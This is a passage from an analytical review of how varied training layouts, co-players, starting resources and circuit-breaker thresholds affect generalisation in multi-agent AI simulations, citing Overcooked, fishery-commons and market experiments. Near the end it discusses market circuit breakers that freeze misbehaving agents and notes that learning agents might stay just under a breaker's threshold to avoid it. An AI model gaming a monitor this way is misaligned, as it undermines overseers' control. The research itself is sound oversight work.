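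In Traffic Navigation, the gap closed mainly because the held-out score rose from 6 to 59. In HarvestPatch, the gap shrank by 53 points, but the held-out score rose by only 16, and the rest came from a fall in the training score. That fall is hard to interpret because some levels have more apples and scores on single levels varied widely from run to run. Extra levels therefore helped much less in HarvestPatch, the game most like an economy, than one would conclude from the gap alone.

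### What breadth costs

Cooks that trained in 10,000 kitchens scored 21 per cent lower on their training kitchens than cooks that trained in one kitchen did on theirs. This comparison is rough because the two groups were scored on different kitchens. Capture the Flag allows a fairer comparison, because teams can play each other on a level they all trained on. McKee and colleagues ran these matches and turned the results into Elo ratings, as chess does.

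| Training levels | Elo on the shared training level | Elo on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1245 | 1248 |
| 1,000 | 1142 | 1349 |
| 10,000 | 1124 | 1369 |

On held-out levels, the rating rises all the way down the table. On the training level it peaks at 100 levels and then falls. A team with a lead of D rating points has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

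counting a draw as half a win. On the training level, the 100-level team leads the 10,000-level team by 121 points, an expected score of 67 per cent. On held-out levels the 10,000-level team leads by the same 121 points. Which team is better depends on whether its users expect to leave the training level.

Adding training levels hurt performance only beyond 100 levels. Up to that point, it helped even on the familiar level, where the team trained on it alone did worst of all. A single large level with rare rewards may be hard to learn from, while a mixed set is likely to include some easier levels to start on. The later decline may have come from limited capacity, since the agents' networks stayed the same size however many levels they had to cover.

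In HarvestPatch, training on more levels seemed to benefit an agent's neighbours more than the agent itself. In tests that placed one agent among five from another training run, the highest scores went to agents trained on one level that joined a group trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents trained on 10,000 levels that joined a group trained on one. Perhaps the broadly trained groups left more apples to regrow and the newcomer took them, but the experiment did not test this. An agent's own profit may therefore be a poor measure of whether its training made it a good participant in a shared economy.

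### Varying the co-players

Agents can overfit severely to their co-players even when the environment never changes. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, one each. In one run, the third agent took landmark 3 in 99 per cent of the successful episodes. The researchers then paired it with two scripted agents that each went to a fixed landmark. When the scripted agents left landmark 3 free, the group covered all three landmarks 78 per cent of the time. When they left a different landmark free, the group succeeded 5 per cent of the time or less.

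An obvious remedy is to train with more partners. In their second experiment, McKee and colleagues trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents, and also sixteen in Capture the Flag, with each population learning on a single level. To check whether larger populations really behaved more variously, they introduced a measure called expected action variation:

1. Let the populations play, and collect a pool of situations from their games.
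2. Put every agent in each situation many times and record how often it chooses each action.
3. For each pair of agents i and j in a population, compute the distance between their choices in situation s, d = ½ Σₐ |πᵢ(a|s) − πⱼ(a|s)|, where πᵢ(a|s) is the share of times that agent i chose action a.
4. Average d over all situations and all pairs.

Suppose one agent turns left 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, while another turns left 30 per cent and right 70 per cent. Their probabilities differ by 0.5 for each action, so the distance between them is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A population scores 0 if all its agents behave alike and 1 if no two of them ever choose the same action.

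Larger populations were more varied in all four games. In HarvestPatch, giving four agents different degrees of concern for each other's rewards also increased variety, raising the measure from 0.30 to 0.37. Giving all four the same degree of concern left it at 0.30.

The team then mixed agents from separate populations, so that they met unfamiliar co-players on the familiar level.

| Game | Action variation, eight agents | Score, trained alone | Score, trained in a population of eight |
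|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 0.49 | 192 | 184 |
| Traffic Navigation | 0.18 | 57 | 59 |
| Overcooked | 0.54 | 200 | 303 |
| Capture the Flag (Elo) | 0.44 | 751 | 1123 |

The differences in the first two games were no larger than chance would produce. In Overcooked and Capture the Flag, the benefit was large, and most of it came early. Increasing the number of agents from one to two raised the Overcooked score by 64 points, while increasing it from four to eight added 22.

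McKee and colleagues do not explain why only two games benefited. The amount of variety cannot fully explain it, because the HarvestPatch populations were about as varied as those in Overcooked. More plausibly, the games differ in how much an agent's best action depends on who the others are. In Overcooked, a cook should fetch a dish if its partner is bringing tomatoes, and tomatoes if its partner is waiting with a dish. A driver can dodge oncoming traffic without knowing anyone's habits, and an apple picker in HarvestPatch may gain by picking the nearest apples whatever the others are like. If this is right, variety among co-players should matter most in markets where a firm's best price depends on how its rivals set theirs.

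### Many kitchens, one partner

The second experiment did not settle whether an agent needs many training partners to learn to cooperate with strangers, or whether varied environments can teach it to do so. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility with a method called Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which trains an agent by self-play on a new layout in every episode.

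The first experiment used a small game in which two agents earn a reward for standing on different green squares. In a fixed layout, a pair can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when red meets a partner that also goes up. If the squares move every episode, that convention is useless, and each agent does better by watching where its partner is heading.

Jha and colleagues compared CEC with plain self-play and with fictitious co-play, which trains an agent against a pool of partners saved at different stages of learning. Both alternatives trained on one fixed layout that was not included in CEC's training. All the agents then played on that layout with partners from other training runs. CEC did better than both alternatives, scoring 0.931, compared with 0.955 for perfect play. When the agents could see only the squares next to them, the scores were 0.74 for CEC, 0.61 for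 fictitious co-play and 0.03 for plain self-play. In a version with a second pair of rewarded squares, and so more possible conventions, CEC still did best but was far from perfect, and the scores fell to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08.

The larger test had agents make onion soup in Overcooked. Jha and colleagues trained CEC on computer-generated kitchens and held out the five standard ones that researchers have long used. They trained the competing methods on each standard kitchen separately, with the same budget of three billion steps. One of those methods was E3T, a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and learns to predict its moves.

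With unfamiliar AI partners, CEC had the highest average score in the five standard kitchens, even though the competing methods had trained in them. In 100 new generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. Further training of CEC in one standard kitchen improved its performance there but worsened it in the generated kitchens, a trade-off that also appears in the Elo ratings.

The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in the two hardest standard kitchens, 40 in each. CEC scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. Participants still rated CEC the better partner, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that CEC lost points by adapting to people even when they played badly. Their claim that training in many environments teaches cooperation better than training with many partners therefore holds against fictitious co-play,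 but not against E3T when the kitchen is familiar and the partners are human.

The new kitchens used to test CEC were also partly familiar, because it had already trained among the same walls. The generator took its walls from the five standard kitchens and changed the positions of pots, onions, plates and serving points. The recipe never changed, and both players always shared the reward. CEC also needed a memory of the episode so far, and failed to learn even the small game without it.

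The two studies give good evidence that training in varied layouts improves play in unfamiliar layouts of the same game. Both also found that, in Overcooked, part of this benefit carries over to new partners. When McKee and colleagues paired cooks from separate training runs in held-out kitchens, scores rose with the number of kitchens that either cook had trained in. Neither study changed the rules or rewards between training and testing. In a simulated economy, the nearest equivalent to these tests is a new arrangement of sellers and stock under the same tax and trading rules.

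### Varying both at once

Jha and colleagues also combined the two kinds of variety by giving CEC a partly random partner like E3T's. CEC's score in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They suspected that the combination needed a larger network and longer training.

In November 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues, a team that included two of the same researchers, successfully combined varied partners with varied environments. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), they first trained several CEC agents separately, then trained a new agent with them as partners, again across many layouts. The new agent also had to predict what the game would look like one step later, which depends partly on what its partner does.

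Their results correct the more optimistic reading of the 2025 study. In a game where two agents must meet at the same one of two goals, CEC coped well when the goals moved but did worse with a new partner. With new goals and a new partner, it earned about half as much as the combined method. CEC agents had formed conventions despite their varied training. In one kitchen situation, for example, some preferred to walk left with an onion and others to go to the pot above them.

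The combined method also scored highest with 73 human participants, ahead of CEC and four methods that vary partners. This comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored CEC, so it is unclear whether the combined method would beat it. Some of the improvement came from the prediction task, since performance dropped clearly without it. The experiments do not show how much of the advantage over CEC came from partner variety alone.

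Agents trained in driving simulators show a similar weakness with unfamiliar co-players. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports on agents that trained with copies of themselves for up to 100 billion steps. In traffic that followed a standard driving formula, the agents caused about ten times as many collisions as among their copies, and more training did not steadily reduce the rate.

A little data about the real players that agents will meet can help them a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that driving agents trained by self-play caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes with replayed human traffic. The rate fell to 0.7 per cent when training also penalised the agents for straying from a model built on 30 minutes of human driving. The replayed cars could not react, so the test is a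 rough stand-in for real traffic. Designers of a simulated market might gain more from a small sample of real traders' behaviour than from thousands of extra layouts.

Changing the environment can also produce different co-players. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes a method that penalises agents for entering chosen states of the game. Each set of penalised states leads to partners with different habits, and the main agent then learns to work with all of them.

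### Does counting levels measure variety?

McKee and colleagues point out that 10,000 levels may differ in ways that don't matter to the agents. At least some of the differences mattered in Overcooked, where training on the extra levels raised scores on held-out levels from 0.4 to 274. The extra levels contributed little in HarvestPatch, where an agent trained on one level already scored 97 on new ones, against 113 after training on 10,000. The figure of 1,000 levels therefore applies to these games and level generators, and designers of other simulations can't simply adopt it.

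As with the trader's breaker thresholds, a large set of scenarios can miss the one that matters. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained driving agents on between 100 and 100,000 recorded traffic scenes. With 10,000 or more, they found no significant gap in performance between training and held-out scenes, and the agents reached 99.8 per cent of their destinations. When the researchers altered 13 scenes to put the destinations behind the cars, the success rate fell to 53.5 per cent. Fewer than 2 per cent of the agents in the training data had made a U-turn or driven in reverse. After fifteen minutes of practice on the 13 altered scenes, the agents succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts on them, but this doesn't show whether they could perform the manoeuvre in other scenes.

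Counting co-players has the same problem. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) attributes the weak results of fictitious co-play in a small kitchen to a pool of partners that had mostly converged on similar policies. Expected action variation would detect such a pool, but it can also overstate diversity, because two cooks who take different routes around a counter may be following the same plan. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by having a language model describe distinct strategies in words and then write a program for each. In four games, agents trained with these partners cooperated better with strangers than agents trained with conventional populations.

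Some variation does harm. In *Dynamic Noises of Multi-Agent Environments Can Improve Generalization*, Akrout, Feriani and McLeod (2022) trained agents to manage a simulated epidemic by choosing between lockdown, social distancing and staying open. The agent trained in a simulator based on smooth equations earned an average reward of about 0.8. When the researchers randomly disturbed the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people at every step, the agent chose lockdown 99 per cent of the time and its reward fell below zero. In a third simulator, where individuals infected each other by chance, the reward was about 0.85. The researchers tested each agent in the type of simulator it had trained in, so some of the difference may come from how hard each simulator was. Even so, the random disturbances taught the agent to ignore the state of the epidemic, while the chance events in the third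 simulator followed from how the disease spreads.

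## What changes when agents start rich, poor or unequal?

The effect of resources depends on what they let agents do, such as stay in business, wait out a price war, punish others or refuse to cooperate. An agent may face almost the same problem with two very different opening balances, but a small change in how fast a shared resource renews can determine whether everyone survives.

### How long does the money last?

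In the five-firm market that Karten and colleagues built, starting cash was 500 in every experiment. The daily overhead was 2 and the daily tax on cash 5 per cent, so the cash of a firm that buys and sells nothing follows

C(t+1) = 0.95 · C(t) − 2,

which gives, after t days,

C(t) = 0.95ᵗ · (C(0) + 40) − 40.

The firm goes bankrupt on the first day that this is negative, which is the end of its runway.

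| Starting cash | Day of bankruptcy | Days of overhead the cash would cover without the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 25 |
| 500 | 51 | 250 |
| 5,000 | 95 | 2,500 |

The richest firm starts with a hundred times as much cash as the poorest but has only six times the runway, because the tax takes more than overhead does whenever a firm holds over 40. The firm that starts with 5,000 pays 250 in tax on its first day.

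If a designer draws starting cash uniformly between 50 and 5,000, nine draws in ten will be above 545, giving runways of 53 to 95 days, so the agent will rarely practise being close to bankruptcy. It would be better to choose the runways first and then calculate the cash each one requires. Runways of about 30, 60 and 120 days require starting cash of 146, 828 and 18,800.

Firms that do make sales also end up with more similar amounts of cash over time. If two firms have the same daily income, the tax removes 5 per cent of the difference between them each day, so a gap of 4,500 shrinks to about 45 after 90 days. In a 365-day run, starting cash would barely affect the average score unless it affected which firms went bankrupt early.

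The early days can matter a great deal, though. A firm that starts with 500 can hold its price for seven weeks while its rivals sell below cost, but one that starts with 50 can do so for only about two. A policy trained only on the larger balance could learn to hold its price through every price war, which would bankrupt a firm that started with 50.

### Total, distribution and reserve

"Varying resources" can mean changing the total, the distribution or the reserve. The total is what is available to the whole economy, including anything that renews during the run. The distribution is how much of the total each agent holds or can reach. The reserve is a stock the agents hold in common. Suppose five firms have 500 between them, face the charges above and sell nothing, and the tax doesn't apply to a common fund.

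| Opening position | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100 each | All five fail on day 25 |
| 420 for one firm, 20 for each of the others | Four fail on day 8, the last on day 48 |
| 80 each, 100 in a common fund | All five fail on day 22, unless a rule pays out the fund |

The total is the same in every row. In the second row, one firm has the market to itself for 40 days and could charge higher prices. A designer who only raised or lowered all five firms' cash together would never create that situation.

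Agents can also have unequal access to resources. In a farming simulation in *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), upstream households get first use of the water. Without a tax on the harm that households do to one another, three upstream farmers kept growing richer while every other household was in debt by year 10. Tests with identical agents can't produce this outcome. GovSim, a widely used simulation in which language models share a fishery or pasture, originally gave every agent the same role and the same right to extract, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out.

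### Can everyone survive?

If a shared resource renews too slowly, agents that meet their current needs will use it up. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found the renewal rate at which this begins. Four language-model agents shared an energy store that refilled fastest when it was half full. After using their own supplies, they together needed 11 kWh a round from the store. The team changed only the renewal rate, setting the maximum refill at 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh a round, which made demand 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times that maximum.

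Every run started with 30 kWh in the store. Slowing renewal by a sixth, from a ratio of 1.0 to 1.2, was enough to turn a stable economy into a failing one. At ratios of 0.8 and 1.0, agents from all three model families kept the store close to half full or above. At 1.1, the average shortfall below the half-full level was 13 to 36 per cent, depending on the model, and at 1.2 it was 39 to 58 per cent.

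The agents could still have avoided collapse by switching off some of their demand. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that a common policy could have kept the store at least half full in every condition. Instead, the agents behaved like impatient optimisers, protecting their current supply even though this reduced their later supply. Testing a hundred ratios between 0.5 and 0.9 would probably not have revealed this.

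### A fishery that makes its own laws

GovSim-SelfGovern, which Rehm (2026) introduced in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, lets agents respond to a shortage by making laws. Five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs 7 fish a round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings starves and leaves the game. The fish that remain double before the next round, up to the lake's capacity:

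S(t+1) = min( C(t+1), 2 · max[0, S(t) − Σᵢ rᵢ(t)] ),

where S is now the stock of fish, C the capacity and rᵢ the catch of agent i. If the lake holds 100 and the agents take 35, the other 65 would double to 130, but the capacity limits them to 100. If the agents take 60, the other 40 grow only to 80.

Every run opens with 100 fish in the lake and no savings. The three games differ in what happens to capacity afterwards.

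| Game | Capacity | Sustainable catch at the final capacity | Total catch over 12 rounds, taking half the capacity each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 throughout | 50 | 600 |
| Duress | 100, 85, 70, then 65 | 32.5 | 420 |
| Fatal scarcity | 100, 85, 70, then 56 | 28 | 379.5 |

Five agents need 35 fish a round, or 420 in all. In the duress game, fishing at this rate yields exactly enough if the agents save some of their early catch. In the fatal scarcity game, it leaves them about 40 fish short. All three games start from the same position, so varying the initial stock would not substitute for varying how capacity changes.

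In half of the runs, agents could write laws as short Python programs, test them in a sandbox and pass them by majority vote. A law could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between members or exile someone. Rehm ran each game 40 times with laws and 40 times without, using eight language models with five seeds each. In each run, one model played all five agents.

The main outcome was intact survival, meaning the run lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Exile didn't count as starvation, so a community could expel members and still count as intact.

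| Game | Intact survival without laws | Intact survival with laws | At least one survivor without laws | At least one survivor with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

Laws appear to help when fish are plentiful, but the evidence is weaker than the 22.5-point gain suggests. Rehm paired runs with the same model and seed. In 12 pairs only the community with laws survived intact, in 3 only the one without, and in the other 25 the outcomes matched. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.035. But this was one of six such comparisons, and making more comparisons increases the chance that one looks impressive by luck. After the Holm correction, which accounts for this, the figure is 0.211, well above the usual cut-off of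 0.05.

The gain was also uneven across models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact communities to four out of five, which accounts for almost half of the net improvement, while Mistral Small 4 went from three to one. The effect of scarcity is much clearer. With laws in place, the share of communities that survived intact fell from 75 per cent under abundance to 5 per cent under duress. A researcher who tested only the abundant lake could easily have concluded that self-government protects a community.

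### What a treasury adds

Rehm also ran the fatal game with laws and an opening treasury of 100, more than enough to cover the shortfall of about 40. Intact survival rose from 1 run in 40 to 11 in 40. The uncorrected p-value was 0.002. Rehm left this comparison out of the correction for multiple comparisons, but multiplying the p-value by twelve would still give only about 0.02.

All 11 successes came from three of the eight models. Qwen 3.5 Flash succeeded in all five of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 succeeded in three runs each. The treasury pays out only if the agents pass a law authorizing it. GPT-5.4 Nano never produced a valid proposal, so its agents never received a payout.

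This experiment changed two things at once, because the treasury raised the total by 100 and made the extra common property. Giving each agent 20 in savings would raise the total by the same amount without requiring a law. Comparing the two would show how much of the benefit came from having more resources, and how many communities failed because they couldn't agree on how to share the treasury.

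Intact survival also rose to 27.5 per cent in separate runs where the models had extended reasoning but no treasury. The headline score is the same for both results, even though the communities with extended reasoning succeeded by removing members, while ten of the eleven successful communities with a treasury kept all five.

Without either aid, agents in the fatal game often proposed exile but almost never agreed to it, passing 2 of the 118 exile laws whose preview named someone to be removed. Their willingness to accept exile depended on the state of the lake. When Rehm asked agents to vote on a fixed law that would remove the voter, 4 per cent of votes were in favour under abundance, 8 per cent under duress and 34 per cent under fatal scarcity.

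### Who can afford to punish?

Communities often protect a shared resource by punishing those who take too much, but punishing can be expensive. In the fishery that Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated, an agent's wealth changes each round by

harvest − consumption − cost of punishing someone − penalty for being punished,

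where the last two terms apply only if those events occur. An agent with negative wealth starves. One that barely covers its consumption therefore can't afford to punish an overfisher, and a penalty that a rich overfisher would hardly notice could remove a poor one. These consequences follow from the rule, since the experiments varied the growth rate of the fish and did not compare rich punishers with poor ones. Being able to pay doesn't guarantee that an agent will punish, either. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a study in which reasoning-focused models opted out of costly punishment more often than others.

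The fish's growth rate changed which kind of group did best. Gupta and colleagues first simulated agents that followed simple rules, running each condition 100 times. When fish grew slowly (a rate of 0.2), groups that started out restrained lasted longest. When fish grew quickly (0.6), mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted restrained ones, in which some agents starved because they caught too little. A level of restraint tuned at one growth rate would therefore work poorly at the other.

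The pattern was less regular with language models. At the slow rate, three larger models, like the simple agents, survived longer when they started with altruistic norms, but smaller models collapsed early whatever their norms. At the fast rate, the smaller models often lasted longer with selfish norms. Each condition had only ten runs.

### The rich player can walk away

Unequal resources also give some agents bargaining power. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) studied this in an investment game for four people. In each of ten rounds, one player receives 10 coins and the other three each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players choose how much to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides the fund among them.

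One such rule, which the team calls liberal egalitarian, pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute. Suppose one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone contributes everything. The fund grows from 16 to 25.6, and each player gets 6.4. The poorer players gain, but the rich player would do better to contribute nothing. Then the fund is only 9.6 and the poorer players get 3.2 each. When all four start with 10 coins and contribute everything, the same rule pays each of them 16, so nobody has a reason to hold back.

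Koster and colleagues trained a neural network to find a more popular rule. They first trained other networks to imitate how people had played and voted, then rewarded the rule-making network for winning votes from these virtual players. Training covered eight endowment settings in equal proportions, with 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 coins for each poorer player. The team says this broader range "helped avoid overfitting", but reports no comparison with a narrower one.

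The resulting rule pays players roughly in proportion to the fraction they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half. In the main test, 2,508 people played under this rule and one of three alternatives, then voted.

| Alternative | How it divides the fund | Vote share of the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
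| Liberal egalitarian | In proportion to the fraction contributed | 54.5% |

The learned rule's advantage over its strongest rival, the liberal egalitarian rule, shrank as inequality grew, which an average across endowments would not show. The learned rule won 64.5 per cent of the vote when everyone had 10 coins, 54.5 per cent under moderate inequality and 47.4 per cent under the greatest inequality, where there was no reliable difference between the two.

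All five settings in this test (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 coins) had also appeared in training. The people were new, so the experiment shows that the rule carried over from virtual players to real ones, but it doesn't test whether the rule works with unfamiliar endowments. A group with two rich players and two poor ones would have tested that.

A further experiment shows why tests should include unequal endowments even when the main worry is about co-players. The team trained a second rule in the same way, but with virtual players that maximised their own earnings instead of imitating people. With equal endowments, real people had no clear preference between the two rules, so testing only that setting would have missed the second rule's fault. Under inequality, the second rule paid mainly the poorer players, and the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. Overall, 57.2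 per cent of 736 participants preferred the rule trained on imitations of people.

### Later work on learned allocation

A wider range of endowments is useful only if the virtual players respond to it as people would. In their review *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn that models of human players can be quite poor outside the conditions they were trained on. A follow-up method they describe, HCMD-zero, addresses part of the problem by repeatedly collecting votes from people, retraining the virtual players and improving the rule. It started from a random rule and, after about seven cycles, produced one that was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

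Another follow-up, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), gave four players a common pool of 200 units that carried over from round to round. Each round, an allocator hands out units, and players decide how many to keep and return the rest. The returned units grow by 40 per cent, with the pool limited to 200. If the allocator gives players units in proportion to what they last returned, anyone who returns nothing receives nothing in every later round. Under that rule, 60 per cent of games with real people lasted all 40 rounds, but none did so with all four players still taking part.

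The learned allocator avoided this trap by excluding free riders for a few rounds and then making them a new offer. It also shared more equally when the pool was full and became stricter when it was low. Players earned about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional rule. The team then wrote a simple formula that imitates this behaviour, in which the fraction of the pool shared equally is

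w = (R / 200)²²,

where R is the current size of the pool, and the rest goes out in proportion to past returns. A full pool is shared entirely equally, a pool of 190 about one-third equally, and a pool of 180 only one-tenth. In tests with people, the formula matched the first learned allocator on total earnings and distributed them more evenly. A retrained allocator later earned more than the formula, but participants still preferred the formula.

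The team chose the exponent of 22 using virtual players whose pool always started full. Pools sometimes ran low during play, but by then each group had a history of generous offers and of who tended to return them. A group that started with 100 units would have no such history. After an equal first round, the formula would divide units almost entirely in proportion to returns until the pool was nearly full. Anyone who returned nothing in that first round could receive almost nothing for a long time, so a low opening pool would be a useful held-out scenario for this rule.

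## What changes when the circuit-breaker threshold moves?

A circuit breaker determines whether an agent can trade at all, whereas starting resources limit what it can afford. Moving the breaker's threshold can change which agents are in the market and for how long. If the agents know the threshold, moving it may also change what they do before they reach it. But some moves make no difference, so a long list of thresholds may produce only a few distinct scenarios.

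### How a breaker works

A circuit breaker has five parts: the quantity it monitors, the threshold, the action it takes, how long the action lasts and how trading restarts. The same threshold can be harsh or harmless, depending on the other four.

The US stock market's breaker halts everyone at once. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and advisers from trading firms, describes how it works:

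1. Each morning, a program calculates three trigger levels, which are 7, 13 and 20 per cent below the previous day's close of the S&P 500 share index.
2. During trading, it compares the index with these levels every second.
3. If the index falls by 7 per cent before 3:25 p.m., the exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent causes another 15-minute halt. Each of these halts can happen only once a day.
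4. If the index falls by 20 per cent, the exchanges close for the day.
5. After a 15-minute halt, each share's main exchange reopens with an auction that matches the waiting buy and sell orders.

SWARM's circuit breaker freezes one agent at a time while the others keep trading. High toxicity or too many violations can trigger a freeze, which lasts for a fixed number of 15-step epochs. Freezing single agents changes the mix of agents still trading, whereas a market-wide halt gives all traders time to think.

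In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. Their breaker would monitor several quantities, including volatility, sudden increases in transactions between agents, one group's control of resources, and the rate at which agents create new tools. It would first respond locally, such as by raising transaction costs or limiting the request rate of particular fast-moving agents, and would pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. A halt would trigger an investigation, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it, rather than after a set time. Overseers would also need to track any work that a stopped agent had delegated to others, because that work could otherwise continue elsewhere.

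The proposal gives no thresholds, so anyone who builds it will have to choose them for each quantity and each tier.

### What SWARM measures

To estimate how likely an interaction is to do harm, Aiersilan and Savitt start from a score v̂ between −1 and 1. Progress on the task has a weight of 0.4 in the score. Rework, errors caught by checkers, and the partner's engagement have weights of 0.2 each. A formula then turns the score into a probability:

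p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v̂)).

The soft label, p, is the estimated probability that the interaction is beneficial. A score of 0.5 gives p = 0.73. A yes-or-no label would record that interaction as safe and discard the 27 per cent chance of harm.

Toxicity is then the average of 1 − p over accepted interactions, and welfare is the total of the agents' payoffs. In the scenario used to test the breaker, a beneficial interaction creates 2.5 units of value and a harmful one destroys 1.5, so an interaction with p = 0.7 has an expected surplus of

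0.7 × 2.5 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 1.30,

which the two agents share equally. The program then subtracts taxes and other charges and adds a bonus for reputation. It also calculates an expected harm to others of 3 × (1 − p), which is 0.90 in this case. Agents bear a set share of that harm, and in this scenario the share appears to be zero. The welfare figures would then leave the harm out.

### Five thresholds, four conditions

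The threshold test used seven scripted agents: three honest, two opportunistic, one deceptive and one adversarial. Each threshold had five runs with different seeds. The table gives the average and standard deviation.

| Threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 ± 0.009 | 38 ± 3 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 ± 0.011 | 109 ± 12 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 ± 0.006 | 144 ± 11 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 ± 0.008 | 147 ± 12 |
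| 0.80 | 0.327 ± 0.008 | 147 ± 12 |

Toxicity is lowest at a threshold of 0.35, which Aiersilan and Savitt call the optimal operating point. It is about four standard errors lower there than at 0.65, and that gap is too large to attribute to the choice of seeds. The small difference between 0.50 and 0.65 could be chance.

At 0.20, welfare collapses to about a quarter of its value under the loosest breaker. Aiersilan and Savitt describe such low thresholds as giving up welfare for "minimal toxicity gains", but in their results toxicity was highest at 0.20. A likely reason is that the breaker was freezing honest agents. In a separate check, honest agents had an average p of 0.742, which is a toxicity of 0.258. A threshold of 0.35 leaves such agents alone, while 0.20 freezes them and leaves more of the trade to others. That check may be unreliable, because it also gives adversarial agents an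 average p of 0.098, which is below the formula's minimum of 0.119.

The results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.80 are identical to the last reported digit, so the breaker must have frozen the same agents at the same moments in both cases, or frozen nobody. The five settings therefore tested only four conditions. A designer who trained agents on 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 might think the training was varied when it repeated one scenario four times.

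### Is 0.35 the right threshold or just right for these agents?

The threshold of 0.35 seems to work because it lies between the average toxicity of the honest agents and that of some of the others. If honest agents took on harder tasks, with more rework and more errors, their average toxicity might rise to 0.38, and the same breaker would freeze them too. Since the sweep used one mix of agents, 0.35 may be overfitted to that mix. Aiersilan and Savitt also didn't test any thresholds between 0.20 and 0.35 or between 0.35 and 0.50, so the best threshold even for these seven agents could be 0.28 or 0.42.

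The best threshold also depends on whether harm to others is counted. With the breaker at 0.35, the average interaction has an expected surplus of 1.30 and causes an expected harm to others of 0.90, for a net value of 0.40. At 0.65, the surplus is 1.19 and the harm 0.98, for a net value of 0.21. Looser thresholds increase welfare partly because the welfare measure omits this harm. Toxicity is an average per interaction, so it doesn't account for how much trade takes place. A market with very little trade can have high toxicity and still do less harm in total, which may have happened at 0.20.

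The paper's most prominent claim, that strict governance reduces welfare by 40 per cent without improving safety, comes from comparing two scenarios that differ in almost every way.

| | Baseline | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunistic, deceptive and adversarial agents | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Value of a beneficial interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Loss from a harmful one | 1.0 | 1.5 |
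| Transaction tax | None | 10% |
| Breaker threshold | None | 0.35 |
| Probability of an audit | None | 0.25 |
| Reputation kept from one epoch to the next | 100% | 85% |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Welfare | 181 | 109 |

The strict scenario adds an opportunistic agent and an adversarial one. Equal toxicity despite these additions could mean the rules worked. We cannot tell how much of the 40 per cent was due to governance.

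The threshold sweep is a better guide because it changes one rule and keeps the agents and payoffs fixed. Tightening the breaker from 0.80 to 0.35 improved safety, reducing toxicity by 8 per cent, but it also reduced welfare by 26 per cent. In similar sweeps, changing the other rules improved safety less. Removing the 10 per cent tax raised welfare from 109 to 136 and lowered toxicity slightly. Part of that welfare gain is an accounting artefact, because the tax reduces the agents' payoffs and the welfare measure does not count the revenue. Raising the audit probability from zero to 0.50 left toxicity at about 0.30, and letting agents keep their full reputation reduced it only to 0.292.

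This pattern may occur because the agents are scripted. A tax or an audit penalty changes their accounts but barely changes what they do, while a freeze removes them from the market. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that their agents cannot adapt to the rules. Learning agents might behave better in response to audits or stay just under a breaker's threshold, and either response could change the ranking of the rules.

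In companion experiments with a charge for expected harm, adaptive acceptance reduced toxicity by 34 per cent and raised welfare by 137 per cent at the full charge, which suggests that adaptation could matter a lot. In other companion experiments, agents based on Llama 3.1 8B proposed eight times as many interactions as scripted agents, while GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 interactions in a market with deceptive traders. A breaker that relies on a running average would have far more evidence about agents that interact often than about those that rarely do. None of these experiments moved the breaker's threshold.

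### Agents that stay near the threshold

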